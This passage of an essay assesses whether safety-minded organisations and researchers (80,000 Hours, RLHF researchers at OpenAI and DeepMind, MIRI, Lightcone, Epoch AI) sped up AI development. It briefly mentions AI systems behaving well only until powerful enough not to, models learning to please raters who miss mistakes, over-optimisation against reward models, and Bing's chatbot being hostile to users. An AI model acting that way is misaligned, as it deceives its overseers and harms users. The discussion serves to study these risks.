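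Writing a report with OpenAI's policy staff had led the academic to trust the company more. Almost all the staff who cared about safety had since left, and some felt that OpenAI had used them. The academic thought such cooperation had made the companies look more trustworthy than they were. Encouraging people to join them had also drained universities of staff who could have criticised the companies or advised governments independently. One proposed remedy was to have readers complete a short questionnaire before opening these job listings, like the checks some investors face before buying a risky asset.

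Such a check would take little effort, and it would put the warning where people make the decision. The advice article also needs updating. 80,000 Hours has edited it since Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, but its list of leading companies dates from summer 2024, and its latest news of OpenAI is a legal dispute that continued into 2025. The article presents Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a good example to the industry without mentioning that Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, which anyone choosing an employer now would want to know.

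### Placements, mistakes and the yardstick

80,000 Hours states the possible harm better than the funders in the earlier cases. Its article warns readers that they might help to cause a catastrophe, whereas Open Philanthropy's page on the OpenAI grant did not mention speeding up AI. Its disclosure of its ties is good but incomplete, with a gap about Moskovitz's investment. It has also changed its conduct more clearly than those funders have, by narrowing the listings on its job board and rewriting its advice.

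80,000 Hours' placement totals and employer satisfaction scores show whether its job board fills jobs, but not whether those jobs made AI safer or brought it sooner. The difficult part of estimating that is working out what people would have done without its help, which 80,000 Hours has experience with. *Our mistakes*, its public list like GiveWell's, says that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy questioned some of the people whose career changes it had counted as its greatest successes. She concluded that it had overstated its effect on them by a factor of two. A correction like this reduces its blame for harmful placements as well as its credit for good ones.

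The list includes an error that closely parallels the AI dispute. Before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research, and the person who took the advice later regretted publishing work that might help others develop dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this error even though it involved a single call.

There is no similar entry about jobs at AI companies, because 80,000 Hours stopped updating the list in early 2023, shortly before Ellen's letter. Barnes has admitted that the disclaimer was neglected, but he attributed the narrower OpenAI listings to a loss of confidence in the company, which leaves open whether the earlier listings were a mistake. The list now directs readers to the organisation's reviews for its current thinking. In the next review, published in September 2025, 80,000 Hours said that leaving out "opinionated reflections" to keep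 the review short had made it more positive than it would otherwise have been.

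## Alignment researchers and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some safety-minded people who took jobs at AI companies did research that the companies later built into products. The most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Its effect on the pace of AI development is even harder to estimate than a grant's, because a research method has no price and several teams were working on RLHF at the same time.

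### How RLHF works

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it can continue a document, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. The simplest remedy is supervised training, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF usually comes after that and has three steps:

1. The model gives two or more answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
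2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, a standard formula turns the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into a prediction:

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

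Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the third step, training usually adjusts the language model to increase *r* − *β* × *d*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and *β* sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the language model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly but no person would like.

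People usually find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, so RLHF can train a model to give better answers than its teachers could write. It also teaches a model what to avoid, since people can reject bad answers. But the model learns to produce what people approve of, and if they can't spot a mistake, they may reward it.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and eventually ran the company's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he explained his reasons for working on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly.

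He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble. People might be unable to judge what a very capable system was doing, or the system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. His team was interested in more advanced methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person decides who is right. These methods also needed expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical. A working version of RLHF would show that this kind of training was feasible and let researchers study how it failed.

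The safety case for RLHF therefore depended heavily on the work that followed it. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks very little followed. In *What just happened?* (2026), he writes that the companies never really moved on to principled ways for people to check AI behaviour. Christiano has conceded part of this. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

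Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a commercial benefit from the start, because a model that does what its user asks is both better aligned, in a modest sense, and a better product.

### From simulated agents to ChatGPT

Christiano first thought of testing the method with computer-generated feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, convinced that language models were the most important place to try the method, and his team completed the first version for language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the results until they seemed ready for products. Some team members, led by Ryan Lowe, then applied the results to OpenAI's commercial models. Christiano left at the start of 2021, before this work reached the public as InstructGPT.

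| Year | Company | Work | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | First RLHF paper | Taught simple behaviours to simulated agents |
| 2019–2020 | OpenAI | First language model papers | Improved short texts and summaries |
| 2021 | OpenAI | WebGPT | Answered questions by searching the web |
| 2021–2022 | Anthropic | Assistant papers | Built a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot |
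| 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT | Followed customers' instructions |
| 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow | Held conversations under set rules |
| 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Offered a free chatbot to the public |

John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, led the work on WebGPT. Ngo remembers him justifying it as an alignment project on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several alignment researchers joined him. Another former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling them that this was a poor reason. As far as Ngo knows, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

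Irving had a similar influence at DeepMind. Hassabis doubted that a system could get far with language alone, and DeepMind had paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Irving argued that language contained much of what people know about the world. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the work on Sparrow. According to Ngo, Hassabis said that he had expected Sparrow's method to fail because it seemed too easy, but added, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

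Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment research. Ngo objects that Anthropic invented an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

The best-known measurement of what RLHF could do comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' outputs, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI used the answers and rankings to train GPT-3 models of several sizes, first by imitation and then with RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of the trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model without this training that had 175 billion.

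Both models have been obsolete for years, so the result matters now only as evidence about the past, and even that evidence is limited. People may prefer a small model that follows instructions to a large one that ignores them, even if the small one knows far less. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out that the small model had probably been fitted too closely to the tastes of OpenAI's raters. Ngo at first thought this made little difference but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the apparent advantage. He also wrote that the larger model had already gone through supervised training, which would, if true, make the result strong evidence that RLHF adds a lot to supervised training. But the paper's summary calls the larger model simply GPT-3, so the result more likely shows what the two kinds of training achieved together.

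### Would supervised training have been enough?

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He believes it succeeded because it was an easy-to-use assistant, launched when few people realised how good language models had become. He thinks people would have found out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

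In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said that RLHF was practically the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said a year and a half had passed between the two without any other company setting up RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument. But Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model in that time.

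The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. Text-davinci-002 had only supervised training, while its successor, text-davinci-003, had RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter had been unimpressed when talking to the earlier model and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. However, OpenAI had trained the earlier model to imitate answers that people had rated highly, so it too had benefited from a form of human feedback. The two models may also have learned from different texts.

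Habryka's second piece of evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was hostile to some users in February 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it with the best available substitute for RLHF, and he described the result as "economically unviable". But his account of its training relied on guesses by Gwern. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Ngo states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, but the 2023 discussion did not establish this.

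One commenter suggested that supervised training and RLHF produce good answers of similar quality, but that RLHF is better at preventing bad ones. This fits most of the evidence. A chatbot with only supervised training might well have become a sensation too, but a large company would have been more nervous about keeping it online. Christiano is probably right about the initial excitement, while Habryka has the better case about the products and investment that followed. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing its internal comparisons from 2022.

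### From weeks to days

When Christiano and Habryka put numbers on their views, they were closer than they had sounded. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. These figures implied an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does.

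They differed more over how much of this was due to RLHF. Habryka said at least half, which on his figures is at least four to eight weeks. If the share was only a tenth, Christiano's figures would give about one to three days. Habryka's estimate is near the top of the two-week to two-month range given earlier for the money in Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

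His estimates are low partly because he believes someone else would soon have done the same thing. He gave the example of Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if his colleagues had argued against the work. Ngo applied the point to the whole field. The teams at DeepMind and Anthropic that came closest to building something like ChatGPT also included alignment researchers, and each team could say that the others would go ahead anyway.

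The formula from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose RLHF would have arrived 12 months later if nobody else had stepped in. If one team thinks there is a 90% chance that others would have kept to the same schedule without it, its expected effect is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months. If all the alignment researchers had stayed away and outsiders had only a 50% chance of keeping to that schedule, the researchers' joint expected effect would be 0.5 × 12 = 6 months.

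Anyone who defends alignment researchers by saying that others would have developed RLHF anyway has to discount its benefits to safety as well as its harms. One commenter oversimplified this by arguing that if others would have developed it, the researchers had achieved nothing for safety, and if not, they had done harm. Christiano replied that it matters when and how people do something, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good.

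### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that progress now reduces overhang by using up easy gains, which makes later progress slower and less abrupt. He wrote that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and investment would then catch up suddenly. He would rather see the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because the cheaper system would leave far more room to scale up quickly. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, which would make time in that later period worth more than time now.

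The trade can be written down. Suppose RLHF brings the dangerous period forward by *a* days but makes it last *g* days longer, and a day of safety work in that period is worth *k* earlier days. Then:

net gain for safety = *k* × *g* − *a*

With *a* = 10 and *k* = 5, the net effect on safety is positive if the later period lasts more than two days longer. Christiano's main claim was more modest. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back, in which case *k* × *g* is a little smaller than *a* and RLHF still does some net harm to safety.

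Ngo doubts that *g* is positive at all, because research builds on earlier research and an early start normally leaves people further ahead later. He also complains that safety advocates have used the argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining limit, but the boom has drawn vast sums into chip supply too. Ngo cites a figure attributing 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI investment.

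He also remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the risk of a hardware overhang. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make the overhang larger. That plan is good evidence of how sincerely Altman held the argument, but it is not evidence of whether the argument is true.

One of Ngo's readers defended the argument as being about the speed of progress at a given level of capability, whatever the date. If powerful AI arrives earlier, it has fewer chips to run on, so even AI systems that improved their own software would do so more slowly. Ngo's point about research building on itself does not rebut this. But the reader conceded that impressive demonstrations might attract more investment in hardware, which could undo the effect.

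That concession is a serious problem for the argument as applied to RLHF, because ChatGPT was such a demonstration. It made people less likely to be surprised by AI later, but it also helped bring in money for more chips. Another reader thought AI would probably start to speed up its own development just as hardware spending was rising fastest, which would make the timing about as bad as possible. The argument could still hold if a later race would have increased the chip supply even faster, but nobody in the debate has shown this. Christiano's 2023 post gave no evidence about chips, so it shows only that the overhang argument could be right.

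### Ngo's history and its corrections

Ngo's history covers more than RLHF. He argues that alignment research at the three companies became hard to tell apart from capabilities research, and much of his history is about the decision to build larger language models. Amodei pushed for larger models at OpenAI, partly because he thought researchers needed stronger models to study human values, and he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Christiano himself thinks that the role of safety-motivated people in training language models is a better argument that they caused harm than their work on RLHF.

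In his biography of Hassabis, Mallaby names Christiano, along with Amodei and Irving, as a supporter of the aggressive scaling that started the race. Ngo disputes this in a footnote, writing that Christiano told him he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo also understands that Christiano argued against the scaling strategy inside OpenAI, while Irving backed it. Christiano seems not to have criticised the strategy publicly while he worked there, so the only evidence outsiders have of his opposition is his own word and his colleagues' memories.

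Ngo also had to withdraw his accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as they get larger and use more data and computing power. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo acknowledged that he had no inside information and had inferred the attitude from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author.

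Ngo also said he had moved a little towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looked bad in hindsight. A reader had shown that Yudkowsky praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on summaries, mainly because it measured how the method breaks down when a model is optimised too hard against the reward model. It is harder to argue that the harm was obvious when a critic as severe as Yudkowsky saw some value in the work at the time.

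### Irving's statement

Irving has said less about RLHF than Christiano has, but he has been more open about his doubts. In April 2024 he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that safety work inside AI companies makes AI safer and also speeds up its overall progress. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks and still thought the arguments for this were often correct, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day". He added that it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

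He left mainly because he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments and companies had to coordinate to make time for it. He told TIME that even companies that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure cannot easily do so. In *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he was leaving the institute to start a nonprofit but said his reasons for joining still held. Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast introduces him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

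Irving does not estimate how much his work sped up AI, and his statement does not mention Gopher or Sparrow. The statement is still valuable because he took part in the work at two companies and describes the acceleration as a normal effect of such jobs. Someone considering a safety job at an AI company would be unlikely to hear this from a recruiter.

### Researchers' accounts and the funders' silence

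These accounts all come from individuals, who can be frank in ways that an institution may not be. Ngo prefers individual statements because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. But each researcher can judge only his own part, and nobody has the task of adding up the separate contributions. Each also relies mostly on memory and has an interest in the verdict. Christiano was assessing his own research, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. Ngo is criticising former colleagues and admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

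A funder would be better placed to look at the whole. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant supported OpenAI during most of the period in which Christiano and Irving developed RLHF there. Christiano was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board to oversee safety. RLHF may well be the most influential alignment research OpenAI did during the grant, but Karnofsky's and Moskovitz's public remarks about the grant concern money and the board seat. Ngo lists Karnofsky among the influential people who have not written a retrospective, and no funder's account of the RLHF work appears to be public.

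The researchers do fairly well on disclosure. Their names are on the papers, and Christiano explains who did what at OpenAI, though he does not say in his post whether he had a financial stake in the company. He had written about the method since 2015, so its intended benefits were public early, but he published his estimate of how much it sped up AI only after ChatGPT's release.

Christiano reports results better than any of the funders discussed so far, giving figures for both his own effect and ChatGPT's. Ngo criticises the original post for not mentioning ChatGPT, which is a fair complaint about an article on the impact of RLHF published in January 2023. Christiano corrected the omission in the comments and a later footnote. He still stands behind the work but admits one large miscalculation about when the more advanced methods would start to work.

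Some researchers did change their work, but the changes are only loosely connected to these judgements. Christiano returned to theoretical research in 2021 without presenting this as a correction, and in 2023 he still favoured improving RLHF. Irving's move to government is the clearest case of someone leaving partly because of the doubts he described.

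## MIRI's unpublished research and Lightcone's closed offices

Irving left DeepMind partly because he was uneasy about speeding AI up. With a similar worry in mind, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, and Lightcone Infrastructure closed its offices in Berkeley, California, in 2023. Both organisations gave something up, which is some evidence that the worry was sincere. It is much harder to tell whether either decision slowed AI down.

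### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new way to build AI that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to the machine learning methods behind today's leading models. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) told supporters that MIRI would not release the technical details any time soon. Under its new policy, most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

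Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", by which he meant making people able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He used two examples from mathematics to explain why such research might be risky. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result instead of a single number. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor would have no reason to hide it. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Since it might take years to find out, he favoured long delays before publishing.

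Fear of speeding up AI was only one of his reasons. He also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and did them little good. Some of MIRI's researchers, himself included, had noticed themselves flinching from ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely once MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms. The policy let them have an idea before worrying about whether to publish it. It was therefore meant to speed up MIRI's own work as well as to avoid speeding up other people's. Ben Pace, who later helped close Lightcone's offices, wrote in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) that he found the policy sensible because it would help MIRI focus.

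Soares acknowledged that secrecy would matter less if AGI came soon, because existing methods would probably get there before anyone could turn MIRI's ideas into more capable systems. But he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. The leading models of 2026 still use methods developed from those of 2018, so MIRI's secrecy has probably prevented less acceleration than it would have if those methods had stalled.

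### What the secrecy cost

Soares listed the drawbacks of secrecy in advance and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would give less help to researchers elsewhere and get less feedback from them. Donors would struggle to judge whether its work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

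Recruitment held up at first, though it fell somewhat short of MIRI's goal of ten new researchers over 2018 and 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new researchers since late 2017 and predicts six to eight by the end of 2019. The fundraiser that followed the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). Neither result shows what MIRI would have achieved with an open policy.

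By 2020 MIRI depended heavily on one funder. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) puts that year's support at $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from everyone else, which makes Open Philanthropy's share 69%. A large funder can question a secretive organisation in private, but small donors have to rely on what it publishes. MIRI still published some research, such as a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but warned that this was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging its largest project.

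### "Largely failed"

In the same update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

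MIRI did not discuss whether outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, although Soares had named the loss of feedback as a drawback two years earlier. An Anthropic researcher, commenting on Ngo's *What just happened?*, argues that keeping capabilities questions secret holds science back. MIRI's experience fits that view but is weak evidence for it, since ambitious research often fails when done openly too.

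In the update, MIRI was unusually candid about the research but did not assess its policy of keeping results secret. It has not said how many results it withheld, or whether any of them would have helped AI companies. Soares had said that one benefit of the policy was that MIRI could decide later what to release. MIRI has since given up on most of the project, so it could now publish the harmless parts and say roughly how much it still considers dangerous, but it does not appear to have done so.

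MIRI's strategy has since changed almost completely. In 2018 Soares insisted that its alignment research was not a form of outreach or persuasion. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI had turned to public advocacy, and its leading hope was that countries would coordinate to prevent anyone from creating powerful AGI. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting to align such systems at all.

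### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone opened its offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and for members of the effective altruist and rationalist communities. (Rationalists, many of whom met through LessWrong, try to improve how they reason, and many of them worry about AI.) The offices cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, or roughly $1.4 million a year including staff time. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices.

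Pace announced the closure publicly in LessWrong's *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023* (2023). About a month later, Habryka and Pace (2023) gave their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which published messages they had written to the offices' users. Habryka explained that the offices' value depended on the surrounding community being roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had come to doubt that it was, and the collapse of FTX had greatly strengthened his doubts. He now thought Lightcone was likely enough to be doing harm that he could no longer justify "pretty indiscriminately" helping the community grow.

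Much of his worry was about AI. He wrote that the community and its ideas had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain. He suspected that warnings about AGI had mostly made people more eager to build it. He also complained that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and said he was only slightly better able to judge their character than he had been with FTX's leaders. He had drafted many of these points in October 2022, before FTX collapsed.

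Habryka also feared that much of his own recent work had been bad for the world, and said that keeping interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices was "probably a terrible mistake". He suspected that some of his gloom came from disliking how professional his social circle had become.

Pace shared the worry about who benefited. He named FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic among the main projects that drew on the community's resources, and didn't think they were built on the values he cared about. He also complained that managing two sites took too much time, that the space was hard to experiment with, and that few new collaborations had started there. Lightcone might well have closed or changed the offices for these practical reasons alone, so the closure is not a clear example of an organisation giving something up to slow AI.

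### The argument in the comments

Commenters on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* disagreed about how much the community had sped up AI. One estimated about five years in expectation. Habryka gave only about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalists had sped up AGI by more than a decade, because within a decade computing power would have become cheap enough for someone else to try the same methods. Both figures are far larger than the few days Christiano estimated for his own work, but they cover the whole community, and neither came with a calculation.

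Commenters also argued about Habryka's claim that many alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. One guessed that this was true of 10% to 20% of the field. A DeepMind researcher agreed that a good part of his own work served that purpose and defended it, but objected when Habryka put all of DeepMind's safety work in the same category. Another commenter asked what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office in 2023. Habryka would presumably answer that the same community was still producing similar people and projects, but neither he nor Pace gave figures on where the offices' users went to work.

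The best reason to doubt that the closure had much effect came from a reader, who believed that the organisations using the offices had raised money for a new one within weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. If so, Lightcone stopped taking part in work it distrusted, but the work continued. The formula used earlier for jobs at AI companies also applies here. If there was, say, a 90% chance of a replacement with 0.9 of the original's value, closing the offices would remove only 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or about a fifth, of their effect, good or bad.

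### From the offices to Lighthaven

Lightcone kept running LessWrong and turned the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, into an event venue called Lighthaven. When a reader asked why this was a priority if the offices might have been harmful, Habryka replied that Lighthaven mostly charges its users, which makes them less inclined to flatter their hosts. Lighthaven mainly hosts events and programmes. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's team, whereas more than 100 people had near-permanent access to the old offices. A Lightcone team member added that they had invested in a community they "later came to regret investing in", but had never concluded that physical spaces were unimportant.

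These differences are real, particularly the greater selectiveness. But choosing people more carefully helps only if Lightcone is good at telling who will do harm, and Habryka had just explained how hard he found that with Anthropic and FTX. In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, a September 2023 dialogue with a colleague, he was still worried about the community, though he said his thinking had changed a lot since the closure.

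Lightcone has been fairly open about its funding, mostly when asked. In the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Habryka named Open Philanthropy, SFF and, in 2022, FTX's charitable fund as its main supporters. Lightcone had bought the hotel with a loan of about $16 million from Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round. Habryka's criticism of Anthropic suggests that the loan did not keep him quiet, but mentioning his tie to Tallinn alongside that criticism would have helped readers. By mid-2023 Lightcone was short of money, which Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 282* attributes to unexpectedly expensive renovations and unexpectedly small grants.

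### Credit for steps not taken

MIRI and Lightcone were already well known when they made these decisions, so people noticed. A less prominent group may get no recognition. In *What just happened?*, Ngo praises MIRI for keeping its research private. He also praises Janus, a pseudonymous researcher. As Ngo understands it, Janus knew more than a year before it became common knowledge that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, and did not publicise this widely.

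A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), a small research group in Prague, commented on Ngo's essay that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". At a retreat in early 2023, ACS had discussed giving language models space to work through problems, making the models better able to act on their own, and building better software around them. The group saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and returned to theory. The commenter thought pursuing them might have made ACS larger and its members richer and more famous. Instead, ACS had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

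He later added that this described 2023 to 2025, and that ACS's funding had grown in 2026. Another commenter put its total funding at around $2 million, mostly from SFF and more recently from Coefficient Giving. Small theoretical groups often struggle for money, so it is hard to know how much of the earlier trouble came from ACS's silence. AI companies have since built products on ideas similar to those ACS describes. This makes the ideas' value more believable, but it also suggests that keeping quiet delayed them very little.

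A funder who wanted to reward restraint would have trouble recognising it. Suppose a tenth of research groups have held back a valuable idea, and all of them say so. If a fifth of the other groups make the same claim, whether dishonestly or because they overrate their ideas, the share of claims that are true is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%

Now suppose funders start paying for restraint, and three-fifths of the other groups make the claim. The share of true claims falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or 16%, so the reward makes the claims less believable. One commenter made the same point by noting that anyone can claim not to have done something.

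Another commenter suggested that a researcher could write down a dangerous idea and publish only its hash, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code. Once other people have discovered the idea, the researcher publishes the text, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that the text existed on the earlier date. But a hash proves only the date. Someone who had considered using hashes said that showing an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A researcher could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the few that came true.

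Ngo replied that communities which give credit for restraint will do better in the long run, even if they stay small because many people can't make the sacrifice. He called ACS one of the healthiest parts of the field, but admitted that it was unclear how much his praise was worth. He also accepted that he was recommending sacrifice while having money and prestige from his time at OpenAI. The ACS researcher thought changing the incentives would be better, because people who repeatedly give up money and status tend to talk themselves into believing that the profitable choice is harmless. One commenter proposed the easier reform of counting harmful actions against people, since a product launch or a published paper leaves evidence, unlike restraint.

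### Two changes of course against the yardstick

MIRI stated its expectations well, publishing the likely drawbacks of its policy along with the reasons for it. Within about two years, it reported that its main project had failed, and then changed its strategy. However, its account covers the research much better than its influence on AI companies, and omits its part in DeepMind's founding.

Lightcone stated its expectations less clearly, since the reasoning behind the offices became public only when it closed them. It has been more candid about its errors than any of the funders discussed so far, and it acted on its doubts while the offices were still in use. It has reported little about results. The published messages give costs and attendance, and Habryka said only that he might write a longer retrospective sometime.

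Changing course without measuring the effect is therefore only part of an account. It shows that people took a worry seriously enough to give something up, but not whether the worry was justified or the change helped. Nobody could have measured how many days of AI progress the offices caused or the closure prevented. But two years later, Lightcone could have asked former office users where they worked, and published how many had joined frontier AI companies and in what roles. Such a survey would be even more useful now that Lightcone also distributes grants.

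## Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group founded in April 2022, publishes most of what it learns about how fast AI is improving, whereas MIRI stopped publishing partly because it feared speeding AI up. Epoch tracks AI models, chips and data centres, forecasts progress, and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. Safety funders have paid for much of this work. In 2024 Epoch built a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI without telling many of the contributors who was paying. In 2025 several of its staff left to found Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

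### Who pays for Epoch

Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $1.96 million in June 2022. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. When Open Philanthropy gave another $6.9 million in 2023, it described Epoch's work as helping people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast its economic effects.

The sums in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to $47.8 million from this grantmaker by October 2026, including a single grant of $22.7 million that month. Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025, and SFF gave $646,000 in 2026.

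Epoch also earns money from the companies it measures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have been clients, as have investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and puts the profits into its public work. It also owns some chip and AI shares, but does not publish a list of them. It expects these shares to gain most when its work matters most, which is close to Tallinn's argument for investing in AI.

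### How a benchmark can speed AI up

A hard benchmark shows developers where their models are weak, and a record score brings publicity that can attract customers and investors. The benchmark helps developers more if they can run it themselves. If only Epoch can run it, a company learns how well a finished model does. A company that has the problems and answers can test dozens of unfinished versions and keep the changes that raise the score, even if it never trains a model on the problems.

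Repeated testing also inflates the final score. If a model can solve a share *s* of such problems, its score on *n* of them will usually fall within this distance of *s*:

margin of luck = 2 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

With *s* = 0.25 and *n* = 250, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. If a company tests 20 equally good versions whose scores vary independently, the highest-scoring one will, on average, score about five points above its true level.

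Forecasts affect AI development less directly, by persuading people that more spending on AI will pay off. A reader raised this worry in 2022, commenting on the forum post *Announcing Epoch* that The Economist had featured Epoch's data under the title "The blessings of scale". A member of Epoch's team replied that writing about scale was unlikely to make big companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to do so. The team member also recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

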